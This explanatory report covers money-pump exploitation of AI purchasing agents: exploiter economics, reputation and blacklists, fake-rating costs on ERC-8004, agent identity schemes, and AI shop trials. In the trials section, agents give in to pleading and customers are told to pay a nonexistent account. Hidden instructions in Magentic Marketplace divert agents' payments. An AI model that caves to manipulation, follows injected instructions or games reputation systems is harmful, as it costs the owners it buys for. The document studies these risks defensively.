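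Experiments suggest that long memories can damage cooperation even when no agent plans to cheat. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested copies of seven open-weight models in four games where selfish choices hurt the group, varying how many past rounds the models could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could see two rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. With no history, cooperation was close to zero in two of the games, so a short memory was often best.

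When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with invented cooperative records of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. The models were older and played against copies of themselves, not suppliers trying to take their money. Still, an owner who wants lasting relationships with suppliers could keep past positions and prices in a ledger that its software checks, without putting every old dispute back into the agent's context.

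## Shared reputation, blacklists and warnings among agents

A ledger limits what one company loses, but an exploiter can still take a few dollars from each of many companies. By pooling what they know, the first victims could protect the rest. How well this works depends on what the companies share and how easily the exploiter can return under a new name.

### What companies could share

| What companies share | Example | What it can stop |
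|---|---|---|
| Ratings of trading partners | "This supplier scores 35 out of 100" | Suppliers that need a good name to get business |
| A list of barred identities | "Refuse all offers from this account" | One identity, at every company that uses the list |
| A description of the exploit | "Agents that compare contracts on two criteria out of three will pay to swap in a circle" | The trick, whoever tries it |

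A rating lets each company decide how much risk to take, so it works best against suppliers that plan to stay in business. A blacklist is simpler to apply, but it doesn't stop an exploiter that opens a new account. A description of the trick works even against a stranger, but someone has to understand the trick well enough to describe it, and the exploiter can look for another flaw.

### How many victims one identity can reach

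Suppose the exploiter runs one cycle of swaps against each company it meets, and each company detects and reports this with probability d. On average, it takes 1/d exploits to produce the first report. If the warning takes effect only after D further victims, one identity yields about 1/d + D exploits. Let g be the gain from each exploit, c the cost of making the offers and I the cost of a new identity. Exploitation pays only while

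**g × (1/d + D) > I + c × (1/d + D)**

For the purchasing agent, g is $3 and c is 60 cents, so each exploit leaves $2.40 to pay for the identity. The table shows the most an exploiter could pay for a new identity and still break even.

| Chance that a victim reports | No further victims | 5 further victims | 50 further victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $240 | $252 | $360 |
| 10% | $24 | $36 | $144 |
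| 50% | $4.80 | $16.80 | $124.80 |

Faster warnings hardly help when victims rarely report. In the top row, cutting the delay from five victims to none lowers the limit only from $252 to $240. Better detection also does little when warnings are slow, since with a delay of 50 victims, raising the chance of a report from 10% to 50% lowers the limit by less than a seventh.

Few people would investigate a $3 loss, so the top row is probably the most realistic if reporting depends on people. But a company whose own ledger blocks the third swap could report the attempt automatically. If one company in five did this, d would be at least 20% even if nobody else noticed anything, and companies with ledgers would protect those without.

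D is measured in victims rather than hours, and an exploiter that deals with AI agents by email can approach many companies at once. If it reaches 500 companies in an hour and a warning takes an hour to spread, it earns $1,200 after paying for its offers, even if the first victim is certain to report it.

The formula also shows why a description can achieve more than a blacklist. In the middle of the table, an identity lasts for 15 exploits and earns $36. The exploiter in the earlier example spent $62 on queries and expected penalties. If a new identity costs $1, the exploiter recovers the $62 with its second identity under a blacklist and profits from then on. A description limits all its identities together to 15 exploits, so it loses $26 even if new identities are free.

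This assumes that every company acts on the description. If the exploiter can't tell which companies do, the trick is worth trying as long as it works on at least about 8% of them, as calculated earlier. More than 92% would therefore have to act on the warning to stop it.

### Punishing someone who cheated a stranger

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can deter someone who cheats a different person each time, even if people know only what has happened to them personally. Everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. In a community of 1,000 people who meet in random pairs, the number of cheats at first roughly doubles each round, so most people are cheating after about ten rounds. The original cheat then has few people left to take advantage of, so a patient person who foresees this won't start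 cheating.

*Lecture 16* (2023), course slides from Northwestern University, explains how Glenn Ellison strengthened this result in 1994. In the model, two cooperating players get 1 each and two cheating players get nothing, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets more than 1 and leaves the other with a loss. Ellison first let everyone see the same random number after each round, and showed that sufficiently patient players could then sustain cooperation whatever the sizes of that gain and loss. He then showed that they could do so without the random number, and that cooperation could survive occasional mistakes.

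Purchasing agents can't rely on retaliating against everyone after being cheated. A memoryless agent doesn't remember being cheated, and the retaliation would also punish honest suppliers. A player who always cheats does more harm than an occasional mistake, because they keep setting off new rounds of retaliation.

Kandori's other main result uses labels that depend on a player's past behavior, so that others can punish only those who deserve it. Ratings and blacklists are such labels. They work if they stay with the person, which is harder to arrange online.

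*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. Much cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, because a cheat who takes a new name has to go through that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement could support significantly more cooperation, so some disadvantage to honest newcomers is unavoidable as long as names are easy to replace.

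That cost can exceed the losses it prevents. Suppose a registry charges each new supplier $40, enough to deter the exploiter in the middle of the table. If 1,000 honest suppliers join each year, they pay $40,000 in total. An exploiter that used 100 identities a year would have taken only $4,500 from its victims. A refundable $40 deposit would cost each honest supplier only $2 a year at 5% interest, but somebody would have to decide who loses their deposit.

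An exploiter can also use false identities to inflate its reputation, trading under some and praising them under others. John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can practically always pose as many.

### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

The most detailed evidence on shared ratings for AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain (a public database that no single operator controls). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

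Under an intermediate version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent that accepted a task was expected to sign an authorization before its client could rate it. This made false accusations harder, but it would also have let an exploiter silence its victims by not signing. In the version that went live, anyone except an agent's registered owner and operators can rate it, and reviewers don't have to show that they ever did business with the agent.

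Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the records on all three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They counted a reviewer as likely fake if its account got its first money from the same source as other reviewers' accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
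| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Likely fake reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving feedback | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A shared source of money doesn't prove fraud, because one platform may set up accounts for many users. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same few scores and the same tags, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback included no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents there typically use.

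The standard's built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the size of a score, so one reviewer can set it to nearly anything. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 helps less than one might expect. To raise an average from m to a target T when there are already n ratings, an exploiter needs this many ratings of 100:

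**k = n × (T − m) / (100 − T)**

A supplier with 20 ratings averaging 60 would need 60 fake ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost 16 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a more robust measure, such as the median. The median limits the effect of a single extreme score, but enough fake ratings can still control it. If all 20 honest ratings were below 90, 21 fake ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100 for less than 6 cents.

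They also recommend tying feedback to a real payment or task, limiting the combined influence of accounts with the same funder, and making a score more expensive to change when more money depends on it. Proof of payment wouldn't be enough, because the exploiter could pay itself from another account and lose only the transaction fees. If the registry kept a 50-cent fee for each rating, the cost of the 60 ratings would rise to $30. But honest reviewers would have to pay the fee too, and many wouldn't bother to leave a rating.

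Among agents registered on more than one blockchain, scores on different chains also showed no significant correlation. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a survey of payment and trust systems for agents, cites another study that also found many registrations but little real activity.

### False accusations and wrongful exclusion

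An honest supplier can get a bad report by mistake. Suppose it makes 1,000 deals and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a mistaken report. A registry can protect it by requiring several reports before barring anyone, but this also gives exploiters more time. If r reports are needed, an identity lasts for r/d + D exploits. With d at 10% and D at 5:

| Reports needed | Chance that the honest supplier is barred | Exploits per identity | Most an exploiter could pay for an identity |
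|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 15 | $36 |
| 2 | 26% | 25 | $60 |
| 3 | 8% | 35 | $84 |

Such a rule won't stop a deliberate accuser, because a competitor with three accounts can file three reports. Requiring evidence is better, and a money pump leaves good evidence. If both sides sign every swap, the victim can show three signed swaps that brought it back to its original contract with less money, and any company's software can check them. Other tricks are harder to prove. A company that accepted a terrible offer on the hundredth try would have to show the 99 earlier offers, which it could have invented unless the supplier had signed them.

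A thief could also get an honest supplier barred by stealing its identity and trading under it. The supplier would then need a way to appeal and replace its key. ERC-8004 provides only part of this. Anyone can reply to a piece of feedback, but only the reviewer can withdraw the feedback, and even then the original stays on record. Bans could instead expire after, say, 90 days, but an exploiter with enough identities would wait for them to end.

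Agents with the same weights work for different owners, so barring everyone who uses a model would exclude far too many people. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) therefore proposes an identifier for each *instance*, meaning a single running system. User accounts can distinguish one customer's agents from another's, but they can't distinguish between agents run by the same customer.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a broader proposal. An agent's identifier could come with certificates stating properties such as which tools it can use, and with a link to the person or company responsible for it. If a new identity required a new legal entity, it would cost far more than $1. But the organizations that issue certificates can be careless or corrupt. The paper cites evidence that websites with a TRUSTe privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy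 than websites without one. The proposal is a research direction, with no usage or results to report. The paper also notes that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognize them.

### Privacy and competition law

Reports about trades can reveal what a company buys, from whom and at what price. Companies could leave out most of this and share only the accused identity and the type of trick. Identifying the people behind agents can also endanger them and discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

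*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to trace an agent without registering everyone in advance. The victim puts a distinctive phrase or idea, called a *canary*, into its conversation with the agent, and the agent's provider searches for it. In tests on real agents, the provider almost always found simple phrases when nobody was trying to hide. For agents whose owners try to hide, the paper proposes canaries that survive paraphrasing and are hard to remove without making the agent worse at its task. The method wouldn't find an exploiter that runs an open model on its own machines, because there is no provider to search for the canary.

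Detailed public identifiers could even help exploiters. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends linking an agent's identity to its model or software version and its permitted tasks. An exploiter could use this information to find every company whose agent has a flawed model and authority to trade. In the earlier example, where the flaw worked on a quarter of owners, the exploiter lost $17 by approaching 100 companies at random, but it would make $178 if it could choose 100 with the flaw. Publishing a certificate that an agent has passed a test would be safer than publishing its model version.

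Competition law is a concern because the companies that share a blacklist may be competitors. An agreement among them to refuse a supplier can amount to an illegal boycott, and exchanging prices can help them collude. They can reduce the risk by letting an independent body run the list, keeping prices out of it, and each deciding on their own how to respond to a warning. Descriptions of exploits are the safest thing to share because they needn't include prices and they name no supplier, which also largely avoids the problems of false accusation and privacy.

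### Exploiters can share too

Ten exploiters that split the $12 cost of searching for a flaw pay $1.20 each. If they exploit the flaw one after another, they also have to divide the 15 exploits available before the warning takes effect. They do better by attacking at the same time, because they can then reach ten times as many victims before the warning takes effect. Sharing therefore helps exploiters most when warnings are slow.

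Exploiters can also read a published warning and try the trick on every company that hasn't acted on it. Computer-security researchers face the same problem, so they often tell the software's maker first and publish the details only after it has had time to fix the flaw. For agents, that would mean telling the model's provider first, or the agents' owners if the flaw comes from the owners' private instructions.

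### Approved agents at the checkout

In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps online merchants tell approved AI agents from unwanted bots. An approved agent signs its requests with a digital key. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent also tells the merchant whether it is there to browse or buy and whether its user already has an account there. It can include payment details too. The merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Mastercard's scheme also requires agents to register their keys, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

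These schemes make new identities harder to get, because an agent can't add itself to Visa's approved list. But they protect sellers from bad buyers and don't help a purchasing agent that is dealing with a bad seller. Such a seller could also use a valid signature to recognize that its customer is an AI agent and worth trying a money pump on.

The schemes are still small. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported in October that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners, but that its chief executive expected purchases by agents to remain "very small" relative to its business through 2027. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide. In November, Visa began working with more than 50 companies in Asia-Pacific to test, among other things, how merchants should identify trustworthy agents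 (FinWave Japan, *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大*, 2026). No one seems to have published a measurement of whether these schemes have reduced fraud.

### Government work and incident reports

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how companies should identify their agents and control what they can do. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks questions such as what information an agent's identity should include. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST followed it in October with a post on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

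The project plans to produce a practical guide rather than a registry, so there is nowhere yet for anyone to submit entries. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. It could help the company control its own purchasing agent, but not decide whether to trust an unknown supplier's agent.

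The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A developer that learned of a widespread trading flaw this way could repair its own models, but the companies that use those models aren't members.

US agencies also want developers to tell others about incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They concern incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without anyone, including an attacker, telling it to. An agent that accepts a bad swap within its authority hasn't broken those rules, so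 the practices wouldn't normally cover a money pump.

Public databases of AI incidents accept a wider range of cases but depend on a few contributors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had reported more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. A company that has lost $3 is unlikely to report it, so small exploits would rarely appear in these databases unless the company's software filed the reports.

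## What people and AI agents have actually lost

Incident databases rarely record losses of a few dollars, so most of the evidence on money pumps comes from experiments. In several, researchers took real money from people whose answers were inconsistent. Other researchers have tested AI agents for consistency or watched them lose money in trials, but rarely in the same study.

### Pumping people in the laboratory

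Most of the experiments on people use gambles to look for *preference reversals* like those described earlier, where people's choices conflict with the prices they set. People usually choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, which has the larger prize.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologists who first reported the pattern, transcribed an interview with a student who showed it. One gamble gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. The other gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. Both were worth about 385 points on average. He always chose the safer one but priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550.

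Lichtenstein took the participant through one imaginary cycle. He would buy the riskier gamble for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for 401, losing 149 points. He saw that he was losing money as soon as he had agreed to the swap, but he was still reluctant to change his answers, so someone can spot a money pump without becoming consistent. He said that lowering the 550 to 399 would only make him look rational, because he didn't think the gamble was worth so little.

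Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran the pump with real money in 1985, as Braga recounts in *Preference Reversal* (2003). Each person started with $7, chose between the gambles in six pairs, and set a price for all twelve gambles. The experimenters then ran one cycle of the kind Lichtenstein described on every pair where the choice and the prices conflicted. They had said they might make any trade that matched participants' answers, but had not mentioned a money pump. The first group then repeated the whole task, while a second group did it twice without the pump.

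| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Each cycle cost a person the gap between the two prices. Multiplying the averages suggests that people in the pumped group lost about $7.90 each in the first run, slightly more than their stake, and $2.80 in the second, a drop of 64%. In the other group, the amount a pump could have taken fell by 37%, so practice alone probably explains part of the improvement.

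In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a money pump for longer. They showed 83 people one pair of gambles at a time and asked them to choose one and price both. If someone chose one gamble but priced the other higher, they took that person through a cycle of trades for real money, then asked about the same pair again, until the answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people gave conflicting answers, and they needed an average of 1.7 cycles to stop. Only 16 people gave conflicting answers on the second pair, and seven on the third.

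The exploiter in the purchasing example needs 26 cycles to break even. If its target stopped after 1.7 cycles at $3 each, the exploiter would lose about $58.

These people may have stopped so quickly because the pump was so obvious. They also never had a chance to play the gambles, which, as Braga points out, made their preferences between the gambles irrelevant. They only had to give consistent answers. But people in both experiments had to honor trades that followed from their answers, while a real target can refuse.

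People also apply the lesson to other kinds of choices. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment in which people who had been through a money pump became more consistent about imaginary choices, including chances to see a grizzly bear. In a later experiment, explaining the pump with made-up examples worked even though no money was taken. The owner of a memoryless agent could try this by putting such an example in the system prompt.

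### Trading without a pump

People seem to learn less from ordinary trading than from a money pump. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had groups of five people bid to sell gambles. The lowest bidder sold the gamble at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. Each gamble came up five times in a row, and people later chose between the two gambles in a pair.

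Braga's figures cover 60 choices by people with real money at stake. At first, 29 of the choices conflicted with the prices, and in 27 of these the person had chosen the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher. By the fifth auction 18 choices still conflicted, ten in the usual direction and eight in the other. Grether and Cox describe the later bids as generally consistent with people's choices, but an exploiter could still have found a conflict in 30% of cases. The more even split looks more like random error, though, so the same people may not have made the same mistakes again.

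The auctions may also have changed people's prices without making their preferences clearer. The second-lowest of five prices is below the middle one, so sellers who adjust towards the market price will tend to ask for less. The price of the riskier gamble can fall further because its prize is larger. Loomes and colleagues call this adjustment towards the market price *shaping*. When they controlled for it in their own repeated markets, the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become rarer.

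### Inconsistent shoppers

Supermarket records make it possible to estimate how much a pump could take from people's everyday spending. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define a *money pump index*, the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting inconsistent purchases. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁ and bundle x₂ at prices p₂, and write p·x for the cost of a bundle. If each purchase cost more than the other bundle would have cost at the same time, the index is

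**[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)**

In the earlier example of bolts and nuts, a trader who bought each bundle for $8 and sold it to the agent for $10 would make $4 on the agent's $20 of spending, so the index is 20%.

The agent overpays even if no such trader exists. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) explains that a shopper with this pattern could have bought the same bundles for less by changing when they bought each one. The agent could have swapped the two weeks' purchases and spent $16 instead of $20.

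The money pump index can differ from the efficiency measure described earlier, which is based on how far budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Suppose the other bundle would have cost $9 in the first week and $5 in the second. The trader makes $1 and then $5, so the index is 30%. But shrinking the budgets by just over 10% removes the first comparison and with it the contradiction, so the waste is 10% by the efficiency measure. For a cycle of three purchases, Echenique and colleagues construct a case where the waste is zero by the efficiency measure, while the money pump index can be as close to 100% as one likes.

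Two years of food purchases by 494 households in a Midwestern US city, grouped into four-week periods, showed inconsistencies in 396 households, or 80%. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 out of average monthly food spending of $213.

The index covers only the periods involved in an inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that a trader could have taken 6% of everything the households spent. The typical inconsistent household had two inconsistent pairs out of 325 possible. If those pairs covered four separate periods, a perfect exploiter would have made about $51 from the household in two years, less than 1% of its food spending.

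Some of this inconsistency may not have been real. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. In a statistical test, errors as large as the coupon discounts could account for every inconsistency they found, although the test was lenient. Nobody actually took the $12.80, because the trader in the paper is fictional.

### Why money pumps seem to be rare

The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* reports that months of searching turned up no clear case outside the laboratory. Readers suggested casinos, payday loans, and an acquaintance who kept buying game consoles, running out of rent money, and selling them at a loss. But a gambler may be paying for excitement, and the console buyer may just have been bad at budgeting. A real money pump would also be hard to recognize, because each trade would seem like a good deal to the person making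 it.

A simpler explanation is cost. One reader argued that finding a cycle takes effort, and that the victim will notice after a few rounds and change their preferences. If the search costs more than those rounds bring in, the pump isn't worth running. The same calculation applies in the purchasing example, and cheap queries to a copy lower the cost of the search.

The losses can also be too small to notice. In data from one gambling experiment, Glenn Harrison estimated that inconsistency cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Each decision had a 1-in-18 chance of counting, so the average loss was about 12 cents per decision that counted. Braga thinks the true cost could be several times higher, because the estimate assumes that people priced the safer gamble correctly and overpriced the riskier one by as little as possible.

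People may be more careful when they want what they are buying. Peter Bohm offered two used cars, a reliable Volvo and a more enjoyable Opel, to 26 students who had registered as buyers. They had five days to decide, and none of them bid more for the car they liked less. Braga doubts that much can be inferred about gambles from this, since the Opel's appeal, unlike a gamble's prize, was not a sum of money that could inflate its price.

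Simple habits also help protect people. Loomes and colleagues say that people normally meet an obvious money pump only in a confidence trick, and that they probably avoid these tricks by ignoring strangers at the door and unexpected emails rather than by having consistent preferences. A purchasing agent can't ignore emails so easily, because reading them is part of its job.

Competition can also protect people. If an exploiter charges $1 for each swap, a rival can charge 90 cents and still make a profit, and so on until the price is close to the cost of making the offer. If that cost is 20 cents, a cycle of three swaps would then cost the purchasing agent about 60 cents instead of $3. Laibson and Yariv, in *Safety in Markets*, prove a similar result for consumers with unusual preferences over time, who could lose money to a monopolist but are safe from many forms of exploitation in a competitive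 market.

An earlier version by Yariv and Laibson (2004) adds the exception that, if trading has costs, people who misjudge their own future behavior may still lose money through a series of trades. A memoryless agent could be in a similar position if, in each session, it has no information about what it will accept in later ones. Competition also requires rivals who know about the flaw, and an exploiter has an incentive to keep it secret.

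Markets still allow some kinds of exploitation. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies buyers who ask one previous buyer how a lottery turned out and buy a ticket if that person did well. Suppose a $5 ticket has a 30% chance of paying $10. It is worth $3 on average, but three in ten of these buyers will meet a winner and pay $5. The paper also shows that such buyers can sustain speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Unlike a Dutch book, this doesn't guarantee a loss, because a buyer may get lucky.

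### Budget tests of language models

Economists have given language models budget tests like the one with bolts and nuts. If a model buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it has revealed a preference for the first. A chain of such preferences also reveals a preference for the first bundle in the chain over the last. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) says that if bundle X is revealed preferred to bundle Y, the model must never buy Y when X costs less. The efficiency measure is the *critical cost efficiency index*, and a score of 1 normally means perfect consistency.

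In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, averaged above 0.997 on decisions about risk, timing, gifts to others, and food. According to Andrews, the model did better than people in comparable experiments. Taken literally, a score of 0.997 means that shrinking the budgets by 0.3% would remove the contradictions. On monthly food spending of $213, that would be 64 cents.

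A high score is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, partly because the tests used only two goods at a time. A buyer with no stable preferences can also pass, depending on the prices and budgets in the test. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their food budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, far fewer than among the real households.

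Later results suggest that consistency depends on the setting. Wen (2025) found that assigning roles to models makes their purchases less consistent, which matters because owners routinely assign roles to their agents. Another study that Andrews cites extended the test to moral choices and found that these choices varied from model to model.

Andrews also warns that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, as in the three-purchase example above. The money pump index doesn't have this problem, but it can jump after a small change in what a model buys, which makes it less convenient for training.

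Language models also show preference reversals. In the gambling test described earlier, four models' choices and prices conflicted between 31% and 48% of the time, depending on how much they reasoned. People's conflicted about 35% of the time in one experiment with real money and 49% in another with mostly imaginary payoffs. The gambles and methods differed, so these figures don't show whether people or models are more consistent. Nobody ran Chu and Chu's pump on the models afterwards, so we don't know how many cycles they would have gone through.

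### Shops and markets run by AI agents

The best-known trial with real money is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

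Much of the loss came from metal cubes, which customers had requested as a joke and Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave out discount codes when employees pleaded for them, gave some items away, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

An employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. It gave in to requests and did not stick to what it had decided. This looks a little like inconsistency, but nobody was leading it around a cycle.

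In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Losing weeks became rare. The same month, the journalist Joanna Stern reported on a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. The reporters there were trying to break the agent, and they took far more from it than Anthropic's customers, who mostly wanted snacks. They persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

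Other trials have let agents trade with each other. In Microsoft's simulated *Magentic Marketplace*, AI customers looked for restaurants and contractors and paid the AI businesses they chose. Some businesses used fake credentials or hidden instructions to win customers. Hidden instructions diverted all the payments of customers running GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Customers also tended to take the first proposal they received. This was a kind of inconsistency, because the order of the proposals should not matter, but it led to poor purchases rather than a guaranteed loss.

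Agents can also lose money by bargaining badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over consumer goods, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. In Anthropic's Project Deal, published in 2026, 69 employees gave Claude agents $100 each to trade belongings with one another. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents running on a stronger model got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not seem to notice.

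Two of the 2026 studies described earlier show other kinds of loss. In *E-Commerce Bench*, agents paid fraudulent suppliers, and in the *ACRFence* experiment, the restored agent paid Bob a second time.

| Trial | Loss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | More than $200 | Gullibility and plain error |
| Newsroom vending machine | More than $1,000 | Gullibility |
| *Magentic Marketplace* | Up to all of a model's simulated payments | Gullibility |
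| Project Deal | Worse prices for weaker agents | Weaker bargaining |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | Simulated money paid to fraudulent suppliers | Gullibility |
| *ACRFence* | $500 of simulated money per repeated payment | Missing memory |

None of these losses was a Dutch book or a money pump. The repeated payment comes closest to the purchasing example, because resetting the agent made it possible. But the agent's goal was to pay Bob once, and it paid him again because it had no record of the first payment, not because its preferences were cyclic.

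No money pumps appeared in these trials, but that doesn't show agents would resist them, because the customers and businesses had easier ways to take an agent's money. Someone who can get a cube for free by asking has no reason to work out which three swaps would earn $3. As agents get better at refusing such requests, exploiters may have more reason to look for inconsistencies like the ones Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper found.

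### The missing comparison

No study seems to have tested people and AI agents against the same exploiter with the same budget. The experiments on people used gambles, small stakes and a money pump that the researchers ran at no cost to themselves. The trials of AI agents used different goods and opponents, and some used simulated money. Comparing the $7.90 lost by a laboratory subject with the $200 lost by a shop would not show which is easier to exploit.

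Chu and Chu's experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could offer the same gambles to people, to agents that keep a record of each cycle, and to agents that start a new session every time. They could give an exploiter $100 for questions and offers, let each target refuse any trade, and measure the exploiter's profit after costs. With a fourth group of agents, the exploiter could question a copy first.

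Such an experiment would also fill some smaller gaps. No one seems to have published how many cycles an AI agent completes with real money before it stops, with or without memory. The same is true of how often a money pump found on a copy works on a deployed agent, and how much of the profit remains after paying for the search.
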